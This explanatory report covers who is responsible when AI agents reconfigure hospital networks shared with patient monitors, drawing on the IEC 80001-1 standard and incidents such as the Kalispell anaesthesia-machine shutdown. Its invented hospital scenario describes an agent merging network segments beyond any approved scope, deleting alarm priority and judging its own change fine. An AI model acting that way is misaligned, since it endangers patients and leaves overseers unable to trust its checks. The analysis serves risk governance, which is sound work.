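# Assigning responsibility when AI agents reconfigure infrastructure shared with safety-critical systems

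## How a change to a shared network can endanger people

Shared infrastructure means networks, servers or cloud services used for both ordinary and safety-critical work. A safety-critical system is one whose failure or delay can injure or kill people, such as a bedside monitor that raises an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm turns dangerous. On a shared hospital network, that alarm travels through the same switches and cables as the payroll department's email. An engineer who adjusts a switch to improve the email service can delay the alarm, and may not know the monitor is there.

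Hospitals have faced the risks of changes to shared networks for years, but AI agents have more recently begun making some of those changes. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on other systems, such as changing a network setting, without a person directing each step. When such a change hurts someone, several organisations will have contributed to it, and it may be unclear which of them is responsible. The same question arises after failures outside hospitals, such as the US ground stop of November 2026 (an order holding aircraft on the ground).

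### Why monitors and office computers share a network

Hospitals traditionally built a second network for patient monitoring to keep it separate from other traffic, according to Extreme Networks, a vendor that sells to hospitals that want to run monitoring on their existing network. Sharing a network avoids the need for a second set of switches and cables on every ward and people to maintain them, and the monitors often have to pass readings to other hospital systems anyway.

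On a shared network, engineers use software to divide the physical network into segments called VLANs (virtual local area networks). A device in one segment can reach a device in another only through a router, but both segments still run on the same switches. GE Healthcare's *Patient Monitoring Network Configuration Guide* (2018), written for hospital IT departments, states that monitoring traffic therefore competes with all other traffic for bandwidth and for the switches' processors and memory, and that a new switch elsewhere in the hospital can shift the load or make the other switches recalculate their paths. GE's own dedicated network stays mostly unchanged after installation, and anyone planning a change coordinates it with all the parties. GE allows alarms and waveforms onto shared switches but requires separate equipment for raw telemetry, the signal its servers use to determine whether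 there is an alarm.

A manufacturer can predict how its devices will behave on its own stand-alone network, but not on a hospital's network. *11 Questions about IEC 80001-1*, a guide by the US patient-safety organisation ECRI to the international standard for hospital networks, concludes that the hospital and the supplier therefore share the responsibility.

### How the harm happens

GE Healthcare's monitors need a network that delivers each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) from the bedside to the central station within 250 milliseconds and loses no more than 5 packets in a million. The loss limit applies to one direction between two particular endpoints, so a network with a very low average loss rate can still exceed the limit for one bed.

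Delay is probably the easier limit to break by accident. When a link is full, the switch holds packets in a queue. Suppose the queue can hold 4 megabytes, which is 32 megabits, and the link carries 100 megabits a second. A packet that takes the last place in the queue waits 32/100 = 0.32 seconds, so the delay at a single switch exceeds GE's limit. If the queue is already full, the switch discards the packet. Someone downloading a spreadsheet wouldn't notice either event. GE therefore asks for priority rules that send monitoring packets ahead of other traffic, and removing such a rule is dangerous even though every device stays connected.

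A delay of a third of a second is unlikely to hurt anyone by itself. Harm is more likely when a link stays full, because devices then resend lost packets or drop their connections, and the delay grows to many seconds. 24x7 Magazine, a trade publication for hospital equipment technicians, gives the example of remote nerve monitoring during surgery. If the monitoring link has to restart at a critical moment, a gap of a few seconds that would barely be noticeable in web browsing may cause the team to miss a warning, and the patient may suffer nerve damage. For alarms, the German standards body DIN considers the decisive measure to be the total time from the alarm until someone establishes the cause at the patient's side. Network delay adds to the time a nurse needs to notice the alarm and walk to the patient.

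A connection can also disappear without anyone noticing. On 18 January 2026, the central monitoring system of a heart intensive care unit lost contact with its server twice, around 11 am and 1 pm. Staff found out at 4 pm, when they went to review the recordings and found them missing. Jabin's *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* reports that the system gave no alert when it stopped capturing data. A trained user tried to restart the system but failed, and the IT department had to restart the main computer. Jabin found no confirmed injury, though the missing data made it impossible to check fully. Nothing in the case points to a network change as the cause, but a change that cut the same link would also stop the data without an alert, and staff could easily take the silence to mean that patients were doing well. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology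 Threats of 2026* ranks hospitals' unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second on its list of ten hazards.

For overload, the best-documented case comes from Kalispell, Montana, in 2015. Tinlin and Cipolli (2016), in *Incorrect Network Connection Simultaneously Crashes Multiple Anesthesia Machines*, tell it from both sides, Tinlin as head of the anaesthesiologists there and Cipolli as a vice president of Mindray, which made the machines. A technician moving an anaesthesia machine plugged both ends of a network cable into wall sockets. This made a loop. Switches copy a broadcast message to every port, so in a loop the copies circulate and multiply until they fill the network. Six anaesthesia machines and eight monitors, in use in two adjoining buildings, shut off together and would not restart until staff unplugged them from the network. That took 15 to 20 minutes. No patient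 came to harm, but every one of them had their anaesthetic, monitoring and mode of ventilation changed. (Mindray's version is milder: when its engineers reproduced the fault, the screen went blank but the ventilator kept running.)

The Kalispell network carried only Mindray equipment, so office traffic played no part. The risk is probably higher on a shared network, which has more sockets and more people plugging things into them. GE Healthcare warns of much the same mechanism on shared networks, where cross-connecting two switch ports, in the same VLAN or in different ones, may flood one network with another's traffic and force monitors to reboot.

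Part of the fix in Kalispell was to turn off PortFast, a switch feature that lets a newly connected device use the network at once instead of waiting while the switch checks for loops. Mindray and the hospital's engineers independently concluded that this would help. PortFast is convenient for office computers but was the wrong setting for these machines, and nobody had reason to think about it until they all went dark. Software changes can cause similar trouble. Ken Olbrish, who administers imaging systems for a hospital group near Philadelphia, told 24x7 Magazine that a software change on one system may break its interface to another.

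A backup that runs on the same network as the main system can fail along with it. In Kalispell, a second Mindray machine was no use as a spare because the loop had stopped all of them. The group's few machines of another make kept working because they were not on that network. A ward that sends alarms to a central screen and, as a fallback, to nurses' phones has the same weakness if both routes pass through one switch. Jabin recommends that the heart unit evaluate redundancy, and a good first step would be to trace which switches the backup route uses.

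### What AI agents do in infrastructure work

Agents diagnose faults, install software patches and change configurations. In May, HPE (2026) announced agents for its office and campus networks that repair missing VLAN settings and retune wireless equipment to relieve congestion, all "without human intervention". The wireless agent can go beyond predefined operating ranges based on learned usage patterns. One customer, the UK Ministry of Justice, credits the system with contributing to a cut of about 75% in service-desk tickets. That figure comes from HPE's announcement, and ticket counts are a poor guide to safety because they measure how often office users complain. HPE's executives gave a more modest account in an interview for Fierce Network's *HPE targets ‘low-hanging fruit’ in self-driving networks push*, saying that they focus on common, repeatable problems and that customers choose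 which actions run automatically and which wait for approval.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does similar work on cloud systems. Microsoft released it generally in 2026 and reports running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated. According to Microsoft, the agent can run any command that an administrator could type into Azure's command-line tool, including commands that change configurations and create resources. In review mode, a person approves each infrastructure change; in autonomous mode, the agent acts without that approval. Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous mode. According to AWS's *What's new*, Amazon's agent has been able to modify resources at a user's explicit request since August 2026, but the feature is off by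 default and the log links every approval to a named operator.

Cisco breaks the agent's work into five steps: sense a problem, diagnose it, prepare a remedy, validate the remedy and deploy it. Changes that the customer has approved in advance go straight through, others wait in a queue for a person, and the agent can first try riskier ones on a simulated copy of the network. In Cisco's example of a failed diagnosis, an agent confidently reports a loop on a network that has none and recommends shutting down a port. Cutting off the offending connection was the right fix in Kalispell, but when there is no loop, shutting down the port only disconnects whatever is behind it, which might be a monitor.

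Network operators seem to be adopting AI agents quickly. In Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a survey with 1,396 respondents, 51% of the organisations that use AI had agents in production for network operations. The average organisation received about 4,100 alerts a day, while one practitioner could close about 21, and staff closed 46% of alerts without investigating them. Cisco sells products meant to reduce this workload, so the numbers deserve some suspicion, but the reported workload explains why operators want help. There is less evidence about hospitals. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in production, and 72% of leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The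 survey covered all kinds of agents, not just network agents.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many incidents well and then meet one they cannot handle. He worries that the agents will attempt a repair, make things worse and keep trying, and that people will join only afterwards, when they must deal with both the original fault and the effects of the agents' repairs. This is a forecast, but human engineers have already made an outage worse while trying to fix it. *All Systems Down*, a magazine account of a hospital network's collapse, describes how the staff of the hospital's chief information officer, John Halamka, shut off some switches to help an overloaded network. The remaining switches had to recalculate their traffic paths and could do nothing else, so all traffic stopped. The team reversed the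 change within 15 minutes but did not find the actual cause, a loop, until nine that evening.

### Four senses of responsibility

People use "responsible" in at least four senses and can easily slip from one to another during an argument.

One way to be responsible for harm is to cause it. The Kalispell technician caused the shutdown, and so, in part, did a design that let a flood of network traffic turn off an anaesthesia machine. Another way is to have a duty to prevent the harm. GE Healthcare makes the hospital or its network installer responsible for managing traffic, performance and maintenance, and for coordinating planned outages. It provides guidelines, troubleshoots its own equipment under warranty or service contract, and checks the network where a contract provides for it. In Kalispell, Mindray pointed out that the hospital had installed and maintained the network. The hospital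 asked why the machines could not withstand one misplaced cable, and Mindray promised software improvements. Both seem to have had a point, because a hospital and a manufacturer can each fail in a separate duty at the same time.

Authority to accept the risk is the sense of responsibility that people most often overlook. Some risk, called residual risk, remains after every reasonable precaution. A risk owner is the person or organisation that has authority to accept or refuse this risk and answers for the decision. Neither account from Kalispell names anyone who had decided beforehand that the hospital could accept the risk of a loop stopping every machine at once. The technician had no authority to make that decision.

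The law can require someone to pay compensation even if they did nothing wrong personally, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. An AI agent can cause harm, but it has no money and cannot explain its actions to a coroner, so duty, authority and liability for compensation have to rest with people or organisations.

### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital keeps its bedside monitors and infusion pumps (which deliver drugs at a set rate) on one network segment and its office computers on another, but both segments use the same switches. A contracted network company runs the network day to day, which makes it the infrastructure operator. It is also the deployer, the organisation that put an AI agent to work there and gave it access to the switches. It bought the agent from an agent provider, which built it on a model trained by a separate model developer. The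 monitor maker has given the hospital limits on delay and packet loss much like GE's. The patients are dependent parties because their safety depends on a network they have no control over.

The agent makes 200 changes a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. One afternoon it correctly finds that the router between the two segments is congested. It merges the segments so that traffic no longer has to pass through the router, and the congestion clears. Office staff stop complaining, and the agent's own check of the result finds no problems.

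But removing the old monitor segment also removed the rule that gave alarms priority. Alarm packets now queue behind office file transfers, and office broadcasts reach every monitor. Whenever the network is busy, alarms reach the nurses late, which could kill a patient who needs immediate treatment. The monitors still show as connected, so nobody on the ward has a reason to check for a problem.

The agent did the job its owners gave it, and nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The model developer has never heard of the hospital, and the agent provider tested the merge on office networks, where it works well. The network company's contract covers congestion and uptime. The monitor maker documented the limits but cannot see the switches. The hospital knows which beds hold the sickest patients but did not know that the agent could merge segments. Any of them might have asked in advance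 whether software should have that power over a network that carries alarms, and someone would then have had to decide. This leaves open which of them should have been responsible for that risk before the agent made the change.

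## How the medical network standard divides the risk

Since 2010, an international standard has assigned responsibility for the risks of hospital networks. The hospital is accountable for the network and must appoint a person to manage its risks. Equipment makers and IT suppliers must give the hospital information and do whatever else they have agreed to in writing. The standard was not written with AI agents in mind, but its definition of change management covers all changes to the network, which would include changes made by an agent.

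The standard is *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (IEC, 2010), usually called IEC 80001-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Towards a Process Assessment Model for IEC 80001-1* (Togneri MacMahon, McCaffery and Keenan, 2013) calls it the first standard to address the risks of putting a medical device on an IT network. ISO (2021) replaced it with a revised edition, but the 2010 text is the first full statement of who should do what.

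### Why nobody owned the connection

In many countries, a company must show regulators how it designed and built a patient monitor before selling it. The nurses who use the monitor need training and qualifications. Far fewer rules covered the step in between, when a hospital connects the monitor to its network. According to IEC, an existing standard required makers to supply some information about devices that connect to a network, and others covered how IT departments plan and maintain networks. No standard covered how to connect medical devices to a general network without putting patients at risk.

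Kielty (2014), in *Development & Validation of an Assessment Method for the International Standard IEC 80001-1*, traces the need for a medical network standard to 2001, when device makers and hospitals found that problems with devices were caused by the network or by other devices on it. Part of the difficulty was that hospital IT departments looked after the network and computers, clinical engineers looked after the medical devices, and the two groups had no shared procedure for faults that involved both.

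Years later, equipment could still belong to neither department. In *Health IT Risk Management* (2017), a guide for hospital executives from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), Scott Nudelman of GE Healthcare describes an anaesthesia system with 14 connections to a hospital's main network. They were out of sight in walls, ceilings and switch closets, and nobody owned any of them. When something there fails, Nudelman says, the departments "just point a finger at each other". GE Healthcare sells the assessments that find such gaps, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but a hospital can easily count its own connections that have no owner.

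The IEC also lists a conflict that dividing duties cannot remove. Changes to medical devices need strict control because an untested change can stop a device from working, but a cyberattack may leave little time to test a patch. An agent that installs patches within minutes would help against the attack but make changes harder to control.

### What each party must do

The standard governs medical IT-networks, which are IT networks with at least one medical device on them. Plugging a single bedside monitor into an office network makes it one. The hospital decides where the boundary lies, based on where its devices are and how it uses the network. If it draws the boundary around the monitor segment and leaves out the switches that the segment shares with the offices, a change to those switches could bypass the whole procedure.

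The responsible organization is accountable for the use and maintenance of this network. It is usually a hospital, but can also be a private clinician or a telehealth company. When a patient uses a device at home under a provider's supervision, the provider is the responsible organization. AAMI compares the role to buying a house, where the owner gets the benefits and also pays for the repairs. A hospital that shares the work with vendors is still the responsible organization, so the invented hospital would keep this role even though a contracted company runs its network.

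Top management means the people who run the responsible organization at the highest level. ISO's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014), a technical report numbered ISO/TR 80001-2-6 that shares the standard's title, explains what they must do before the hospital can negotiate with its suppliers. They must accept responsibility for applying the standard, approve a risk management policy and set the criteria for acceptable risk. They also provide the resources and qualified staff, and make sure that the hospital has a risk manager. IEC (2012) published a separate guide to this stage, covering the decisions a hospital makes before assessing the risks of an individual network.

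Setting the criteria is probably top management's most important task, because every later judgement about a change depends on those criteria. In the invented hospital, top management might have ruled out any change that could delay an alarm beyond the monitor maker's limit, however much the change helped the offices. The network company would then have had a reason to ask whether its agent could make such a change.

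The medical IT-network risk manager is accountable for managing the network's risks, and IEC considers this the most important role a hospital must fill. The risk manager makes sure staff consider risk when they plan a new connection, put the network into use or change it later. In Kielty's account of the requirements, the risk manager approves each change before it goes live and reports to top management on how well the process is working. The main exception is a change permit, which allows a specified type of change without a new assessment.

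A hospital may give this job to an outside contractor. The definition of the role does not exclude an employee of the company that runs the network, who would then approve changes their own employer wanted to make. A hospital that outsources both jobs would be wise to use separate firms.

None of these roles matches the risk owner exactly. Top management sets the limits but does not review each change. The risk manager approves changes, but Kielty describes the people who accept residual risk as cooperating with the risk manager, which suggests that the risk manager may not be one of them. Ownership clearly lies within the hospital. A hospital that wants one person to own the risk should name that person in its own policy.

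Under other rules, the device manufacturer manages the risks of the device itself during design and production. The standard applies only once a hospital has acquired the device and is considering connecting it to its network. From then on, the manufacturer's main duty is to give the hospital the information it needs to connect the device safely.

Providers of other information technology, such as switches, servers and ordinary software, must supply information too. In the invented hospital, this group would presumably include the network company and the agent provider. An agent that manages switches is not a medical device under the standard, because its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. Its provider therefore has none of a device manufacturer's duties under the standard, even though a mistake by the agent could delay an alarm.

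### Safety, effectiveness and security

Risk management under the standard protects three "key properties" of the network. IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Effectiveness is the ability to produce the intended result for the patient and the responsible organization. Data and system security means reasonable protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

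The definition of harm follows from these properties. It covers physical injury, property damage, loss of effectiveness and breaches of security. Togneri MacMahon and colleagues describe the inclusion of the last two as an extension of the definition. A blood test result that arrives too late to guide treatment therefore counts as harm even if nobody can show that the delay injured the patient. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

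The merge in the invented hospital made the network more effective for the offices but less safe for the patients. That was a bad trade under Kielty's guidance for hospitals, which ranks safety first, effectiveness second and security third when staff choose how to control a risk.

Kielty also ranks the methods of control. Designing a hazard out of the system is best, adding a protective measure comes next, and giving people information comes last. For late alarms, putting the monitors on separate switches would design out the competition with office traffic. A rule that gives alarms priority is a protective measure, and a notice asking nurses to check the monitors more often at busy times is information. The invented hospital relied on a priority rule, so its patients were protected only until a person or software removed it.

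### When the standard applies

The standard applies where no single device manufacturer takes responsibility for the network's key properties. If one manufacturer specifies a complete device that includes its own network, the standard does not cover installing it according to the manufacturer's documents, whoever does the work. GE Healthcare's dedicated monitoring network is probably an example. But the standard does cover additions to such a network, and changes to its configuration that the manufacturer did not specify.

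Whether the standard applied to the Kalispell hospital's network would have depended on two facts, whether Mindray had specified the network as part of its product and whether the hospital had followed the specification. Mindray's point that the hospital had installed the network would not have settled the question, because the rule is the same no matter who installs the network.

A single changed setting can also bring a hospital under the standard. Suppose a manufacturer supplies ten monitors with their own switches and specifies how to configure everything. Months later, the network company gives its agent access to these switches along with all the others, and the agent changes a setting on one of them to limit a burst of traffic. The manufacturer did not specify this change, so the hospital should have assessed it first. If nobody at the hospital knew that the agent could reach those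 switches, the hospital has become accountable for a risk that nobody decided to accept. The hospital therefore needs, before an agent starts work, a list of the manufacturer-specified equipment that the agent can reach.

### How information reaches the hospital's risk file

The information starts with the device manufacturer's accompanying documents, which deal particularly with safety. If the device will join a network, IEC expects these documents to explain how to connect it, how it sends information and what minimum characteristics the network must have. They should also warn of the hazardous situations that could arise if the network fails, or if someone misuses the connection or the information sent over it. GE Healthcare's limits on delay and packet loss are examples of these minimum characteristics. An agent could test a proposed change against such limits only if someone had given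 it the figures.

The hospital has to add information that the manufacturer cannot have. Its IT staff and clinical engineers know how the hospital has connected its equipment, and its clinicians know how they use the device on a particular ward. The hospital keeps the resulting analysis and decisions in a risk management file.

Kielty, a clinical informatics manager at an Irish hospital, turned the standard's requirements into 37 questions that a hospital can use to check its own work. They give a good idea of what goes into the file:

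1. Staff list the equipment and software that matter for risk, including everything that connects to a medical device.
2. They identify what could go wrong, both with individual devices and with the network as a whole.
3. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. If they cannot estimate the likelihood, they still identify the possible consequences.
4. They choose measures to reduce the risk, put them in place and check on the working system that they are effective.
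5. They decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, using a written comparison of risks and benefits.
6. Before the change goes live, they look at the residual risk again alongside other recent or pending changes.

The last step is easy to skip, but it matters a great deal for an agent that makes 200 changes a day, because two changes can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, one might move backups to the afternoon and another might route them through the switch that carries the alarms.

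Kielty tried the questions on a project at a large teaching hospital that was replacing three blood gas analysers with eight new ones. The analysers send their results over the network to patients' records in intensive care. Staff had identified the risk that a result might fail to download, and their remedy was to copy it into the record by hand, which created a new risk of copying errors. They also worried about results going to the wrong patient, so they planned to scan patients' identity codes instead of typing them, and checked every month for mismatched record numbers. The remaining chance of a wrong or misplaced result was the residual risk that somebody had to accept.

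The hospital keeps updating the file after the change goes live. It watches for slow performance, high error rates, new security weaknesses and changes in the network's surroundings, and it records events that could disrupt the network. In the invented hospital, the late alarms should have been added to the file this way. But the monitors still showed as connected, so a nurse would have had to notice the delay, or someone would have had to measure it.

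Under the IEC standard, removing a component requires as much care as adding one, and someone has to design the removal. This suits the invented case, where losing the old segment's priority rule did more damage than the merge itself. A hospital also needs an accurate record of its current configuration, or staff will be assessing an outdated version of the network. An agent could make this easier by recording every change as it happens, which busy engineers often fail to do.

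Kielty reads the standard as requiring manufacturers to provide, under a responsibility agreement, any information a hospital needs that their documents leave out. The wording that ISO reproduces is weaker, stating only that additional content "can be made available" under such an agreement. A hospital that relied on Kielty's reading might have no right to information such as how a monitor behaves on a congested network. It would do better to ask for this information before buying the monitor, while the manufacturer still wants the sale.

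### The responsibility agreement

A responsibility agreement is one or more documents, not necessarily contracts, that together define the responsibilities of everyone involved. Each time the hospital connects a medical device or reconfigures the connection, Kielty's questions prompt it to consider whether it needs such an agreement.

The usual parties are the hospital, the device manufacturers and the IT suppliers. ISO suggests that an agreement can also help within a hospital, between the biomedical engineering and IT departments, and Nudelman's 14 unowned connections show why. The agreement may begin as an informal memorandum while the parties are planning. Once the system is in clinical use, a legal contract may be necessary, because the hospital then depends on suppliers to provide particular services. ISO's aim is for the agreed responsibilities to cover the whole life of the network,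 including later changes and the eventual removal of equipment. (ISO withdrew this report in December 2024.)

With more than two parties, the risk manager has to choose between a separate agreement with each supplier and a common agreement for all of them. Separate agreements keep each supplier's information more private and are easier to update. A common agreement lets every party see what the others know and have promised. For the invented hospital, a common agreement would probably have been better, at least for network changes. The monitor maker knew how long an alarm could safely be delayed, the network company knew what the agent could do, and neither had any reason to tell the other. A company that worries about its trade secrets can ask for a non-disclosure agreement.

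ISO offers the RACI chart for working out who does what. The chart is a table with a row for each task and a column for each party. RACI stands for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it). Health-ISAC, a group in which health organisations share information about security threats, uses the same kind of chart to divide security tasks between hospitals and device manufacturers.

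ISO's example of a change that needs an agreement is a software upgrade for network switches and routers. Someone first has to identify the medical devices that the upgrade could affect, which takes either detailed knowledge of every component or help from the manufacturers. Whoever does this should then test their systems with the new software. Where practicable, there should also be a back-out plan, a tested way to undo the change. The agreement sets out how the process starts, who notifies whom, when and with what information, and how the others should respond. ISO noted in 2014 that there were documented cases of such changes affecting medical devices, and gave them as one reason why the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on the security of networked devices.

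The example leaves the hardest part to negotiation, since ISO refers only to "whichever party takes responsibility" for the assessment. The invented hospital might have filled in its chart like this:

| Task | Hospital's risk manager | Network company | Monitor maker | Ward staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the devices that depend on the switch | A | R | C | C |
| Test the monitors with the new software | A | C | R | I |
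| Approve the upgrade | A and R | C | C | I |
| Install the upgrade, and undo it if necessary | I | A and R | I | I |
| Check afterwards that alarms arrive on time | A | R | C | R |

Each row has only one A, so nobody can assume that someone else is answering for the task. If the network company used an agent to install the upgrade, the A would stay with the company.

A chart like this works well for an upgrade that people plan days or weeks ahead. It would not have stopped the merge, because nobody knew there was a change to discuss. For an agent, the parties would have to agree beforehand on the kinds of change it may make.

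### What the standard leaves open

The IEC standard leaves each responsible organization to set its own acceptable level of risk. According to the standard, cost, liability and the organization's mission will affect that decision. Two hospitals could both follow the standard, and one could accept an alarm delay that the other refuses. Some freedom makes sense, because a heart unit depends on its alarms more than a skin clinic does. But the standard assigns no role to patients, who bear the risk.

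The standard does not address legal requirements either. A responsibility agreement can record the network company's promise to test every change, but national law determines what happens if the company breaks that promise, and whether it owes a patient anything. Words such as "shall" mark what an organisation must do to comply with the standard, and Kielty points out that compliance is voluntary. She also warns that a hospital can apply the standard and still end up with an unsafe network if it has too little information or makes poor decisions.

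Even the roles may be less clear in hospitals than they are in the standard. Fitzgerald (2017), in *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network*, surveyed IT and clinical engineering managers in Ireland about what prevented hospitals from applying the standard. The top three obstacles included clarity over roles and responsibilities, even though the standard is subtitled "Roles, responsibilities and activities". The other two were knowledge of the standard and governance of the network. The survey also found that awareness of the standard was low, so many of the managers were probably describing confusion in their own hospitals rather than a fault they had found in the text.

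## What the 2021 revision changed and how far hospitals apply the standard

The current edition of the hospital network standard covers more systems than the 2010 edition, including networks that a single manufacturer has taken charge of. IEC published it in September 2021 and expects to leave the text unchanged until 2028. There is little evidence that hospitals use it. Most studies concern the 2010 edition and suggest that many managers who should have applied that edition barely knew it.

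### A wider scope

The 2010 edition covered IT networks with at least one medical device on them. The 2021 edition applies when an organisation connects a "health IT system" to its "health IT infrastructure". Both terms come from ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2021), usually called ISO 81001-1, which supplies the vocabulary for this standard and others. A health IT system is a combination of elements configured for a specific health purpose. These elements can include software, medical devices, hardware and procedures, so an electronic patient record can count as a health IT system even with no medical device attached. The infrastructure is all the IT assets available to the organisation, including networks, data centres, cloud services and the people who run them.

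The introduction to the IEC text describes infrastructure that carries patient monitoring alongside accounting and social networking, some of it on cloud services run by other companies. In the invented hospital, the switches that the monitors share with the offices clearly belong to the infrastructure, so the hospital could not easily exclude them by drawing a boundary around the monitor segment. The AI agent probably belongs to it too, because ISO's definition includes IT operations and software that outside companies provide as a service. IEC requires the organisation to list the assets that form part of a health IT system or interface with it. A hospital that listed the agent would at least have a reason to ask what the agent could change.

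The first edition did not apply where one device manufacturer took responsibility for the network. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises manufacturers and hospitals on risk management, the revision removed this restriction. This helps hospitals because a manufacturer's network is now covered from the start, rather than unexpectedly coming under the standard when an agent alters a setting on it. Manufacturers that run a system for a hospital can also no longer rely on the exclusion.

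The revision uses the narrower definition of harm in ISO 81001-1, which no longer includes loss of effectiveness or breaches of security, so a late blood test result is not a harm in itself. The hospital must still protect effectiveness as one of the three key properties, but staff who estimate risk strictly by the new definition could give late results too little weight.

### New structure, new roles

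The 2021 edition takes its structure from ISO 31000, a risk management standard for organisations of any kind. The first edition referred instead to ISO 14971, which covers the risks of medical devices. *Revising IEC 80001-1*, by MacMahon, Cooper and McCaffery, reports that hospital IT departments knew how ISO 31000 defines risk but did not know the requirements of ISO 14971. The committee also wanted hospitals to be able to include network risk in their existing risk management. The 2021 edition therefore starts with principles, then describes how an organisation should set up its risk management, and then covers how to analyse and control particular risks.

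The hospital is still accountable for the process even if it assigns the work to another organisation. Most requirements address "organizations" in general, so a supplier can follow the standard too. IEC also expects top management to authorise "the sale or deployment" of a system, which suggests the standard is meant for suppliers as well, since hospitals rarely sell systems. The text makes everyone in an organisation responsible for managing risk, which doesn't help anyone decide who can allow an agent to merge two network segments.

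A "health IT risk manager" takes over from the medical IT-network risk manager, with much the same duties. ISO 81001-1 adds several roles that the first edition lacked, and they fit the invented hospital roughly as follows:

| Role | What the role covers | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | A senior executive accountable for the system meeting the organisation's healthcare needs | The hospital's chief information officer |
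| Developer | Design and development, including maintenance releases | The monitor maker |
| Integrator | Building components into the infrastructure, including installation and configuration | The network company |
| Implementer | Clinical installation, workflow and staff training | The hospital's clinical engineers |
| Administrator | A person who keeps the system running and protected | A named engineer |

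ISO defines the administrator as a person, so an agent cannot hold that role however much of the daily work it does. The integrator can be a company. When the agent merged the two segments, it was configuring the system, which is the integrator's job, but the administrator was already responsible for that system. The network company, as integrator, and the named engineer, as administrator, could each argue that the other was responsible for the change.

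None of these roles includes the authority to accept a residual risk, and neither document defines a risk owner. But IEC expects top management to identify "accountable individuals who have the authority to manage risk". These individuals are closer to risk owners than the roles in the 2010 edition, and a hospital could easily add that they may accept or refuse a risk.

Two useful parts of the first edition, the supplier sections and the change permit, are harder to find in the 2021 revision. The first edition had separate sections for device manufacturers and for suppliers of other IT. The 2021 chapter on organisation and leadership lists manufacturers only among the people a hospital might consult, and a template for the technical information a hospital needs is in a guidance annex. The change permit has no entry in either vocabulary. A hospital that wants to write a change permit for an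 agent would do best to use the 2010 edition's definition.

### What happened to the responsibility agreement

The revised standard still includes the responsibility agreement, but in weaker terms. IEC states that where organisations share responsibility for risk management, "the details will be recorded in a responsibility agreement". The standard marks its requirements with "shall" and does not define "will", so a supplier unwilling to sign an agreement could argue that the sentence is only descriptive.

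ISO's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical device* (2014), the 15-page guide that suggested the RACI chart, contained the detailed advice. ISO withdrew it in December 2024, and IEC gives its own withdrawal date as 15 August 2025. Neither catalogue entry lists a successor. The British catalogue still lists the guide as "Current, Under Review", and an Australian government catalogue lists it as active, so a hospital could buy it without learning that ISO and IEC have withdrawn it. Estonia's standards body also lists four companion IEC and ISO guides as withdrawn between April 2024 and October 2025, including the one hospitals used to assess themselves.

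ISO 81001-1 is the nearest thing to a replacement. It identifies when responsibility for a system passes from one organisation to another during the system's life, and what communication each handover requires. This suits a purchase or an installation, when the parties can meet and exchange documents, but is less useful for an agent that makes 200 changes a day while the system is running. Hospitals can still use the withdrawn guide, and its chart remains a sensible way to begin a negotiation.

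### What the studies found

The most direct figures come from a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, for which Fitzgerald sent a questionnaire to 90 IT and clinical engineering managers in Irish acute hospitals. 27% replied, or about 24 people. Of these, 96% had medical devices on their IT networks, but only 18% knew what a medical IT-network was. Nobody was "extremely aware" of the standard, 5% (probably one person) were "very aware", and 32% were not aware of it. None reported that their hospital had assessed itself against the standard.

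Despite that last result, some Irish hospitals may have followed parts of the standard without a formal assessment. The sample is also small, and Fitzgerald could not include risk managers or chief executives, who might have known more. But people who had never heard of the standard had little reason to answer a questionnaire about it, so awareness among all 90 may have been even lower.

One manager said the main barrier was "where the responsibility rests", with IT or with clinical engineering. Another described constant debate over where to draw the line between the two, such as whether everything from a certain cable onward belongs to clinical engineering. A third used VLANs to separate medical traffic from business traffic but had never read the standard and did not know whether this was acceptable.

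Fitzgerald then asked nine managers from three children's hospitals to try the official self-assessment guide, and seven took part. They worked through its first group of questions on paper, and 83% found the method extremely difficult to use. When Fitzgerald put the same questions into a spreadsheet, with the explanation for each one beside it, 83% found the method extremely easy. Each 83% is probably five of six respondents. The managers had already practised on the paper version, and some were Fitzgerald's colleagues. The improvement is still large for a change that left the wording of the questions alone, and it suggests that part of the difficulty was the layout.

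Hospitals that set out to apply the standard struggled too. Before the revision, the committee collected lessons from a large US healthcare organisation that ran a pilot, an Austrian cancer therapy unit that aimed for full implementation, and an Australian health service that tried it across several organisations. MacMahon and colleagues report three barriers from these cases: top management saw no return on the investment, IT and biomedical engineering departments worked separately, and the standard was too complicated. Participants believed the standard made patients safer, but nobody had measured by how much, so executives found the benefit abstract. Hospitals that had already lost patient records or suffered a computer virus were more willing to implement it.

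The revision only partly dealt with these complaints. MacMahon and colleagues proposed a maturity model, a set of levels that a hospital could work through one at a time, but the published edition has no chapter or annex for one. The 2023 paper *Pathways, technology and the patient* still describes hospitals as having struggled with the requirements, and contrasts them with device manufacturers, who are used to such standards.

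In *IT risk management for medical devices in hospital IT networks*, Richter and Ammenwerth tried to supply the missing instructions. They used the Delphi method, which gathers expert opinions in rounds and feeds the results back until the group agrees. In the first round, 22 experts from German-speaking countries answered open questions about threats and remedies. In the second, 13 of them rated each proposal from 1 to 4, and proposals averaging at least 2.5 were kept. The process produced 49 measures for managing the risk and 18 indicators for checking whether the measures work.

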